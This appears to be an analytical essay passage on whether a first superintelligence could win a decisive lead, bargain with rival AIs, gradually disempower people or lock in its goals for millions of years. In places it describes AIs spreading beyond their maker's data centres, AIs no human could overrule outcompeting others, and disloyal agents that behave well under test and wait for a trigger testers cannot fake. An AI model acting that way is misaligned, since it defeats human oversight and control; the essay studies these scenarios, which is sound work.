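Other measures depend even more on what the company's staff believe or count. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In informal polls in October, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That is more than the ninefold gain in the earlier calculation, but research as a whole doesn't speed up as much as individual tasks do, because experiments still need chips and time. METR found that staff used the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions did not yet drive progress.

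AI could also double the speed of research even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, by raising the pace once and leaving it there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR had not yet found a bottleneck or strong diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence for an explosion, though a bottleneck may not be visible until progress reaches it. In late November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) referred its audience to a TechCrunch story about Anthropic's warning that it was very close to building AI that builds itself. People at Anthropic have the best access to the evidence, but their warning is still a forecast.

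Acceleration could have other causes. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that progress on three had sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the fourth, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems, did not accelerate. A new training method can spread to every company within months, so acceleration caused by one may not help any single company pull away from the others.

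### How large is a lead of seven weeks?

METR's estimate covers one company's speed, but the size of that company's lead also depends on how fast its competitors move. If Anthropic doubles its pace, its lead grows each year by a year of progress at the old pace if its competitors don't speed up, and doesn't grow at all if they double their pace too.

Suppose that two projects follow the same path and one is *L* weeks ahead. If capability doubles every *d* weeks, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

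2^(*L*/*d*).

If capability doubles every four months, or about 17 weeks, a seven-week lead makes the leader only about 1.3 times as capable as its rival, because 2^(7/17) is about 1.3. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader 2⁷, or 128, times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 3 | 128 |
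| Four months | 2 | 16 | about 170,000 |
| Seven months | 3.4 | 128 | over a billion |

Recent leads have fallen within this range. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. These figures track models, and a company's new model sometimes overtakes its own previous one, so seven weeks may understate how long a company stays ahead.

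The gaps between groups of developers are longer. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and METR saw results for three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than anything available to the public. The best project's lead over the second best could therefore be longer or shorter than the published figures.

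The ratio between the leader's capability and a follower's can become enormous while the lead in time stays the same. A follower seven weeks behind will enter the same intelligence explosion seven weeks later, if nobody stops it. If the explosion lasts half a year and ends when software nears the limits of what chips can do, the follower will reach those limits seven weeks after the leader, with roughly equal capability. The leader therefore has limited time to make its advantage permanent. Theft, an employee changing jobs, or a pause to test whether the leader's system is safe could shorten that time. A leader with far more chips than its followers might have longer, because they would improve more slowly and might stop at a lower level.

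### Capability is not yet power

The number 128 is also hard to interpret without a unit. If it means that the leader's software is 128 times as efficient, the leader can run 128 times as many AI researchers on each chip, but a rival with 200 times as many chips could still run more researchers in total. Greater efficiency also doesn't translate directly into victories. A weather service with 128 times as much computing power cannot forecast 128 times as far ahead, because small measurement errors grow quickly whatever computer it uses.

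*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper published by Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human research labour could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. A leader that reached the technology of 2060 while everyone else still had that of 2030 might have weapons that nobody could resist. But to turn a design into a working weapon, the leader would still have to build factories, obtain materials, test prototypes and fix the ones that fail. If AI shortens ten years of design work to a month but construction still takes two years, a seven-week lead could disappear before the first production line opens.

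A sudden lead might turn into power fastest through computer attacks, because they need much less construction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find weaknesses in software on its own. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release, and Epoch AI thinks AI was probably finding them. Anthropic had given partner organisations early access so that they could repair their programs before the public release. A secretive leader with the same capability might have been able to break into many of those systems. The power the model gave its owner depended on how the owner used it and how quickly others could install repairs.

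### Reasons to expect a smaller lead

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that useful intelligence consists mostly of many small tools and pieces of knowledge. Thousands of organisations discover and trade these, he said, so one that worked alone would fall behind those that bought from others. Yudkowsky replied that relatively small changes to the brain put humans far ahead of chimpanzees, without any trade between the two.

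*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, a report by Google researchers, supports part of Hanson's view. According to the summary by the research site DAIR.AI, it rejects the idea of one mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence, and argues that every previous intelligence explosion in human history was social. Language and writing, for instance, made people more capable by connecting them. But innovation could be spread across many minds and still belong to one company. A company with a million AI researchers could have them specialise, criticise one another and exchange discoveries, all inside its own data centres. Hanson's objection is strongest where progress depends on knowledge that only outsiders have, such as how a particular factory works or what patients report after taking a drug.

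In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI progress would be continuous. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, he reasoned, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and it will already be changing the world. He expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. On this view, the first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had powerful AI systems, and people would have had time to see it coming.

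Continuity by itself doesn't keep rivals close together. The formula 2^(*L*/*d*) describes a smooth curve, but it gives a ratio of 128 when *d* is one week and *L* is seven weeks. Under Christiano's argument, followers stay close only if doubling times remain long compared with the gaps between projects. He has also become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He may not have changed his mind about continuity, since people could lose control of systems that improve smoothly.

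The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from developing it into products and adopting it across society, and they argue that adoption takes decades. Hospitals, courts and power companies have to test new systems, retrain their staff and work out who is liable when something goes wrong. A laboratory with a very capable system therefore has far less control over events than you might expect from its benchmark scores.

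Much of the evidence on adoption fits this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Yet adoption inside AI companies has been very quick, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows. An AI company can use a model in its own research without permission from an outside institution such as a hospital, and the feedback loop depends on that research. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection gives little reason to doubt that a leader could pull ahead in capability, but more reason to doubt that it could quickly rule a world whose institutions had barely begun to use its products, unless it could do so without their cooperation.

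Local opposition could also slow the leader. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, by one count that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If an intelligence explosion needs ever more chips, people who live near proposed data centres have some influence over its speed.

### From leading to preventing rivals

Premise 3 requires the leader to use its advantage so that nobody catches up afterwards. It might do this without attacking anyone, by growing until the rest of the world's economy is too small to matter. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows at 3 per cent a year. After five years, the country would produce about 90 per cent of the total. A company that started with a thousandth of world output and also doubled its output every year would produce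 about 43 per cent after ten years.

These figures assume that the others never learn to grow faster. If everyone's output doubles every year, a leader that started seven weeks earlier stays about 10 per cent ahead of a rival that began with equal resources. A steady lead turns into dominance only if growth keeps accelerating or the leader can stop the others from growing as fast. The leader would also have to buy land, copper and electricity, much of it from foreign owners, who could demand a large share of its gains or refuse to sell.

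Control of chips could keep others out for longer than a secret algorithm would, because an employee can take an algorithm to a competitor but can't take a data centre. The most advanced chips come mostly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on printing machines that only one Dutch company makes, so a government with influence over those firms could deny chips to everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements to AI algorithms help mainly at very large scale. A rival that stole such algorithms would gain little without the chips to use them. For the same reason, the leader's own intelligence explosion might slow down until it had built more data centres.

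A leader could also look beyond the Earth for resources. Solar collectors that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would receive more than 2,000 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Whoever built them first could out-produce every country, if nobody destroyed the rockets, factories or collectors while they were still few and vulnerable.

Other states might act before any of this happened. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would have strong reasons to sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Because each major power could do this to the others, none could safely try for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. A state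 with weaker AI than the leader's could still carry out the threat, because it would only need to be able to damage data centres, which are large, use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide.

Nuclear weapons strengthen the position of the states that are behind. A superintelligence that could win any conventional war would still not dominate the world if several governments could destroy its owner's cities. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to find and disable their submarines and missiles, or persuade their leaders not to use them. A very capable system might manage this, but it would have few chances to practise, and one mistake could get its data centres destroyed.

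The threat of sabotage is less convincing if the leader moves quickly or in secret. Sabotage might only delay a project that has copies of its software elsewhere, and if the AI were seeking control, it could already have spread beyond its maker's data centres. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a paper by the think tank RAND that advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Other governments face the same uncertainty and have less information.

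Rival governments might have very little time to reduce their uncertainty about the leader's progress. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's cooperation and could conclude only that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement without that cooperation. If the leader were seven weeks ahead and its capability had begun to double every week, the service would have to finish in less time than METR took, and its government would then have to decide whether the findings justified an act of war.

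## Would it still be a single transition if there were many superintelligences?

If the leading project stays only slightly ahead of its rivals, or governments can credibly threaten one another's data centres, no project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Several superintelligences, or the companies and governments that own them, would then share the world, with none dominant. In this multipolar outcome, premises 2 and 3 are false, and premises 4 and 5 describe a single agent that doesn't exist. Premise 1 can still be true, and so can premise 6, because a world run by twenty superintelligences may not depend on organisms any more than a world run by one would.

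According to Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* asks what would happen in such a world if cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrived quickly, with little regulation and secure property rights. Wages would fall to about the price of a machine that could do the same job, which might be less than a person needs to live on. All income would go to the owners of capital. Humans who owned some would become very rich, and the rest would depend on charity or redistribution. The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees. He expects that machines will always make some human workers more valuable, such as a doctor whose main skill is persuading patients to look after themselves. Grace answers that once a machine can do everything a human can, it is hard to see how the human could earn more than the machine costs to run.

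Software can also copy itself. If every new mind receives a share of a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short. One of Grace's readers points out that settling space only delays this, because the volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and the two-hundredth year of expansion, that volume grows at most eightfold, while a population that doubles every ten years grows about a thousandfold. Another participant says that a society that lets everyone vote and reproduce will struggle to stop people buying elections once a digital mind can pay for a million copies of itself. Humans could lose control of a democracy this way without anyone breaking the law.

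### An economy of copied people

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes one multipolar world in detail. An "em" is a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain accurate enough to behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before anyone builds comparable AI from scratch. Employers then make huge numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human and earns barely enough to pay for its hardware, and the economy doubles every month or so. Humans can't compete for jobs, so they live on their investments, away from the em cities.

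No em or company rules this world, but a team of ems would probably count as superintelligent, so premise 1 is true while premises 2 and 3 are false. Humans keep some influence as owners, though they could easily lose it. Suppose they start with half of all capital and spend 5 per cent of their wealth each month, while the ems reinvest everything. If both groups earn the same returns, the human share falls to about 23 per cent after two years and 4 per cent after five. Biological life could then lose its influence to copies of people, which would have human personalities and perhaps human values.

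Hanson guesses that the age of ems might last only one or two calendar years before something else replaced it. Bostrom also allows for a second transition, in which a later technology gives one of several superintelligent powers a decisive advantage. In either case, the first superintelligence would start a period of rapid change but not determine how it ended.

### Could several superintelligences act as one?

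A defender of the scenario can reply that superintelligences would bargain with one another and then behave like a single agent. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two corporations that want to cooperate. By merging instead of trading, the corporations avoid some of the haggling, contract enforcement and guessing at what the other is hiding, but they have more trouble making managers and staff serve the company's interests. Two AIs might avoid that trouble too, by building a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. Under the EA Forum's definition of a singleton, humanity only has to behave roughly like a coherent agent, so a binding agreement among several superintelligences could count as one.

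Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of resources. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the second has a 40 per cent chance, and the war would destroy a tenth of the resources. The first AI expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 units from fighting and the second expects 0.4 × 90 = 36. A 60/40 split would give the first AI 6 more units than it expects from war and the second 4 more. Any split that gives the first AI between 54 and 64 units is better for both than war. *What is a "value handshake"?* describes a similar deal, in which AIs that can foresee the result of a war divide the universe by strength, or merge into one AI whose goals are a weighted average of theirs.

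The example assumes that the AIs agree about who would win. If the first AI puts its own chance at *p*, the second puts its own at *q*, and war destroys a fraction *c* of the resources, then a split that both prefer to war exists only if

(*p* + *q*)(1 − *c*) < 1.

If the first AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the second thinks its own chance is 50 per cent, they expect 63 and 45 units from fighting. Those add up to 108, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. Superintelligences might forecast wars very well, but each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength, and one that proved it had a secret weapon might help its rival build a defence.

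They also have to trust each other's promises. Suppose both know that the first AI's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent next year. The second could then expect only 18 units from a war and the first 72, so the first would never concede more than 28. Unless the first AI can commit now to keeping the 60/40 split, the second does better to fight at once for an expected 36. AIs would face this problem constantly in an intelligence explosion, in which their relative strength might change every week.

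The resources have to be divisible as well. Two AIs that both want sole control of the Earth's defences can't take 60 and 40 per cent of it. They could hold a lottery with those odds, but the loser would have to give up something it could still fight for. Finally, the arithmetic depends on every unit being equally valuable. An AI that valued each extra unit less than the last would find the split even more attractive, because it would get a guaranteed share instead of a gamble. But an AI whose goal required at least 80 units would get nothing from 60, and would prefer a 60 per cent chance of winning 90.

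In the forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, Jonathan Paulson doubts that AIs could verify one another's promises. Future AIs may have no explicit list of goals to combine, and reading another AI's code might reveal as little about its intentions as a brain scan does about a person's. An AI could test a copy of its rival in a simulation, but the copy might notice the test and behave well. Commenters replied that two AIs could negotiate over the design of a joint successor even if neither could write down its own goals. Such a negotiation seems plausible for systems much more capable than any today, though each AI would still have to check that the other had not tampered with the successor.

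Merging is also harder when the parties disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) finds that when two parties with different beliefs must agree on one machine's policy, the machine can't just add their goals together in fixed proportions. Suppose two equally strong AIs disagree about whether aliens already hold a nearby galaxy. The first thinks this is 80 per cent likely, and the second thinks it is 20 per cent likely. Both will prefer a deal that gives the first AI's goals four times the weight of the second's if the aliens exist, and the reverse if they don't, because each expects to win the bet. The merged AI would act as one agent, but whose goals it favoured would depend on what it later discovered.

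Organisms might benefit from such a bargain. If the second AI in the war example carried out the current wishes of living people, those people would still decide how 40 per cent of the resources were used, which is about 8 billion galaxies on the scale of the affectable universe. But *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI which humans can shut down or redirect would make a poor merger partner, because its overseers could cancel its agreements. If merging brings a large advantage, competition would favour AIs that no human could overrule.

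The same post criticises Hanson's hope that humans could live comfortably among robots, as pensioners can in a foreign country, if the same laws governed both. It argues that AIs able to merge would not need courts to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to maintain laws that also protected human property. This objection depends on merging being easy, but organisms could lose even if AIs cooperate badly. As a commenter on Paulson's post noted, the Spanish conquerors of the Americas fought one another during the conquest.

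A bargain among superintelligences could produce a singleton without supporting premise 2, because the terms would depend on the strength of every party, including those that appeared last.

### Losing influence without a contest

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI tries to take it. People now keep economies, cultures and governments roughly in line with their interests by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. They also have influence without trying, because these systems need human work and thought to run. If AI does most of the work, people lose that automatic influence, and their votes, purchases and strikes have less effect.

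In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, so most production is by people and for people. A company that hands its decisions to faster and cheaper AI will tend to beat one that has humans check everything, and young people have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. Anyone judging the danger by wages would therefore be reassured until quite late.

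Culture has also depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that destroyed the communities that held it usually died with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AIs could keep such an ideology going without human believers. As a small early case, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same character with little prompting. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole process begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, which researchers still dispute.

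Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to oil states, which can buy the loyalty of important groups without taxing the population. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, makes the same comparison but says most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide many citizens with jobs and subsidies. Those two countries better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure food because AI-run businesses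 outbid them for land and energy.

People might try to use one system to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to critics, Kulveit objects that economists tend to rely on the state to solve the problem, while others rely on culture to fix the state and on the economy to fix culture. He says each answer sounds reasonable by itself, but the economy, the state and culture are all losing their need for people at the same time.

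Biological life could lose control of the future without a superintelligence. AI that was somewhat cheaper and better than people at most jobs could be enough, in which case the first superintelligence would arrive after that control was already lost. The loss could also happen without a datable event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, though it also cites a version in which a final shock brings down a weakened society.

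*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 to 1 and calls disempowerment permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. People can lose influence and the means of recovering it at different times. For example, influence might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 over forty years, and people might lose the ability to reverse the fall in year fifteen, when influence was still above 0.5 and few people were worried. Historians might later be unable to tell which law or purchase had made the fall irreversible.

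### Would nobody be left in charge?

The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work, income goes to whoever owns them, and by default the owners are human. A few dozen people lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. If their AIs are honest and obedient, the AIs can warn these leaders before they lose control, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. The essay puts total human disempowerment with well-aligned AI at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that people should sometimes want to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and shares their aims.

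Kulveit replied in the comments that formal ownership can continue after the owner has lost control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though monarchs long ago lost any say in how the government spends it. AIs that work for a ministry or a corporation may likewise serve the institution's interests over those of the person nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power through gradual, peaceful change. Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove out another, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. On that reading, the British monarchy is a better precedent for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

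If the essay is right, gradual disempowerment would leave a few organisms with enormous influence, as in the earlier case of the ruler with loyal AI systems. This might happen in stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AIs working alone, so the first people to lose out would lose to other people who use AI.

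Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual story underestimates resistance. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who believe they are losing their livelihoods form movements that win elections or start conflicts. Jedlička suggests that just expecting very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a social singularity. If he is right, the decisive event could be a revolt or a war years before any superintelligence exists. The local campaigns that have stopped American data centres are a modest sign of such resistance, but they have not yet slowed the industry much.

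People may also be able to keep what matters to them without controlling AI directly, which is the starting point of *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The paper cites a distinction between domination, in which AIs exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which people become less able to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AIs play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Only disenfranchisement directly concerns the scenario's claim about influence.

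### Good beginnings and bad endings

Two forum posts from 2025 argue that organisms would probably lose out even if the arrival of powerful AI went fairly well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects humanity to survive, because keeping people alive would take so few resources that AIs would do it even if they cared about them only slightly. Humans might live very well, but their tiny share of the resources in space would permanently limit how far they could grow. The post recommends a long pause in AI development, because humanity could wait a thousand years and still claim far more of the universe than it would get this way. One commenter replied that the predicted outcome is fragile, since humans would die out if the AIs cared a little less and would share real power if the AIs cared a little more.

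*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes even more favourable assumptions: the AIs are somewhat kind, defences stop any one of them from rapidly pulling far ahead, and an agreement protects the Earth. It still predicts that most biological humans will die or give up their biology within 10 to 80 years. Some digital minds will want to grab as much as they can, and those that do will leave more descendants. Once they have used up the rest of the solar system, the protected Earth will be the nearest untouched supply of matter. These minds think so fast that a single year could contain thousands of years of their history, so even an agreement meant to last for centuries might fail within a few years.

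The second argument depends heavily on the claim that one greedy lineage is enough. A coalition of stronger AIs could find such a lineage while it was small and destroy it, as governments suppress pirates. The post accepts this, but says the coalition would have to form before competition had changed its members' values. Its author is unsure of the argument and also considers the optimistic starting assumptions unrealistic. A sceptical commenter compares the exercise to planning for the Industrial Revolution in 1712, when people could see the first steam engines but could not foresee most of their effects.

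### What still needs a winner

One way to test whether a claim depends on a winner is to imagine that the first superintelligence had never existed and that the second, with different goals, had arrived a month later. If the first would have conquered the world, its absence could change what happens to every reachable galaxy. In the 60/40 bargain, its absence would change the terms. In an economy of thousands of competing firms, or in a slow handover of jobs and offices, it would probably change very little, because another system would soon have done the same work.

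So one system's creation could decide everything only if one system prevailed over the rest, but biological life could lose its influence in any of these worlds. It would keep some influence wherever a party to a bargain, or the owner of a large enough share of the machines, was still accountable to living people.

A defender could instead treat the arrival of advanced AI as a single long transition. Thousands of systems would then together shape the outcome, and a law passed in the tenth year might matter more than anything the first superintelligence did.

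## Could one set of goals last for millions or billions of years?

Even a superintelligence that defeated every rival would decide what happens in distant galaxies only if its goals lasted long enough to get there. The history of human institutions gives little reason to expect that. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their allies conquered it. Premise 4 requires goals to last at least millions of years, and billions if they are to govern the settlement of the affectable universe.

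Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could become technically possible for one set of goals to last for millions or billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who first posted it in October 2022, assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence, and they think it makes little difference to the argument. If they are right, a group with human-level AI could lock in the world's values before anyone built a superintelligence, and then choose what kind to build or forbid it.

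Their main worry is global value lock-in. Before such an event, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. A lock-in that isn't permanent also counts if it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is.

The argument is about what someone could do, not whether anyone will do it. People might be able to build an institution that would last a million years but prefer to keep the option of changing their minds. The argument also assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of loyal agents, and tries to keep its position. Anyone who uses the argument to support premise 4 first has to explain how one institution came to dominate. It could do so through a lead in AI,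 but most of the major powers could also agree to set one up, and the first superintelligence might have no part in that.

### Storing the goals

An institution could preserve its founders' goals in far more detail than any written constitution by storing minds that can answer new questions. The Bible records some of what its authors thought, but nobody can ask them about embryo research. If researchers learn to emulate brains, an institution could keep copies of its founders and consult them on each new question. If they don't, it could train an AI that discusses thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and keep a copy of that AI.

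Digital storage can also keep a copy exact. A cosmic ray might flip one bit in a file, but a computer with three copies can compare them and restore the version that two of them share. Better error-correcting codes do the same with much less extra storage. Calculations need similar protection, because an error in one step can spread to the next. The simplest method is to run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of 10¹⁸ steps needs only about one and a half times as much hardware per step as one of 10¹², even though it is a million times as long.

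These methods work only if errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a data centre would destroy all three copies if they were all stored there. The institution would therefore keep copies on several continents, and eventually on several planets, and replace any that it lost. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the goals. Dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano might block out the Sun for years and kill most plants and animals, but AIs don't need food and could keep running on nuclear power.

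### Keeping the agents loyal

Keeping a perfect copy of the goals doesn't help if the agents that act on them stop caring about them. In the easiest case, an AI would keep its goals in a separate file and could learn new facts without changing it. But human values are mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can change what people want. If AI minds are similar, a system that has worked for a century may no longer want what it wanted at the start. Error correction can't prevent this value drift, because it repairs corrupted data, and the system's own learning can change its values without corrupting any.

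Even an AI with a separate goal file would have trouble applying its goals if the world no longer fitted the concepts in them. An AI built to enforce "one person, one vote" would have to decide how many votes to give a mind with a thousand copies. Two agents loyal to that rule might reach different answers without either disobeying it.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting up an unused copy of the original system whenever a hard question arises, since that copy has had no chance to drift. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. But someone would first have to tell the copy what had happened since it was made, and whoever did so could influence its answer. The institution could start several copies, give each the facts in a different order, and let them argue. If their verdict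 depended on the order, the institution would know something had gone wrong.

The institution could reset agents that do routine work every day. Agents that do engineering or research would need to build up experience for longer, so fresher copies would supervise them and approve each new design before anyone used it. The institution could also test its agents in simulated emergencies and inspect their internal workings. Tests alone wouldn't be enough, because a disloyal agent could wait to act until it received a signal that its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise.

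Agents can also vote. Suppose that three copies judge a case independently and each has a probability *p* of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them err, which has a probability of

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.03 per cent with three copies, about 0.001 per cent with five, and less than one in a trillion with 15.

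The gain disappears if the copies all make the same mistakes. If one flaw misleads every copy in the same 1 per cent of cases, the majority will be wrong in those cases however many copies vote. Even a small overlap in errors limits the gain. Suppose each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of its errors affect every copy at once while the rest are independent. A majority of three copies will then be wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, and adding more copies can't bring that below 0.1 per cent. Copies of one system share a design and a training history, so a bad argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest, and voting is much less likely to catch that kind of mistake than a random fault.

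An institution that feared such arguments could ban a line of enquiry, stop all philosophy, or even halt technological progress so that no new questions came up. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop developing. But a society that stopped too early would never leave the Earth, and the ageing Sun would eventually destroy it. So premise 5 makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because a superintelligence that spreads through space will keep meeting situations that its makers never considered.

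They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to, though they have no argument that rules out every source. They also warn that some of the methods would raise severe ethical problems if the agents could suffer. For example, an institution might protect decent goals by resetting and stress-testing billions of minds that hated being treated this way.

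### Rebels and rivals

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this century may be the most important in history. He considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in his case, and in *Weak point in "most important century"* he asks why no emperor has managed to freeze a society for good. Rulers die, and new generations replace old ones. Governments can't see everything that happens, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Many governments also change things on purpose to improve people's lives. Advanced technology could weaken all these causes of change. Digital people needn't age, for example, and whoever controlled the computer they ran on could program their world to reset itself if any important feature changed.

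The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that rivals usually remove dictators before they die of old age.

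Loyal AIs would make internal revolt much harder. *Persistent Path-Dependence* imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. That might not work well, because each copy, like Stalin, would want to be in charge. Finnveden and his co-authors expect purpose-built AIs to be more reliable than copied humans for this reason. If such AIs grew the food, ran the power stations and commanded the army, the rest of the population could not strike or mutiny effectively.

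The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together may do as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The plan would become affordable only if computing got perhaps a hundred times cheaper or the world got much richer. Finnveden and his co-authors think AGI could bring about both. They also doubt that the institution would need to watch everyone. It might only have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for space without permission. People could still be free to criticise it, and even to change its policies by voting if its founders had allowed that.

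Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality would keep values stable. He is reviewing William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that AGI could preserve its makers' values indefinitely. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software also "rots", even though it doesn't age as animals do. A program that worked perfectly 30 years ago may be useless today because everything around it has changed. He also doubts that an AI will keep its values in a module separate from the rest of the system.

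Restoring an AI from an original copy partly addresses this problem, and a firm can't do the same with its founder. It helps less against institutional rot. After a million years of change, a reset copy may be identical to the original but misunderstand the world, and the more the institution teaches it about that world, the less it resembles the original.

Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other source of change. A government with complete control at home can still lose a war. He thinks this danger might end in several ways, including a decisive technological lead, an enforceable treaty that divides the galaxy, and settlements that are easy to defend. Hanson had criticised his essays on this point, arguing that under competition the population would grow until beings had to spend almost their whole lives working. Karnofsky replies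 that such a future would also be largely predictable, although nobody had chosen it. The remaining possibility is a world that stays open to unpredictable change, perhaps because people deliberately keep it open.

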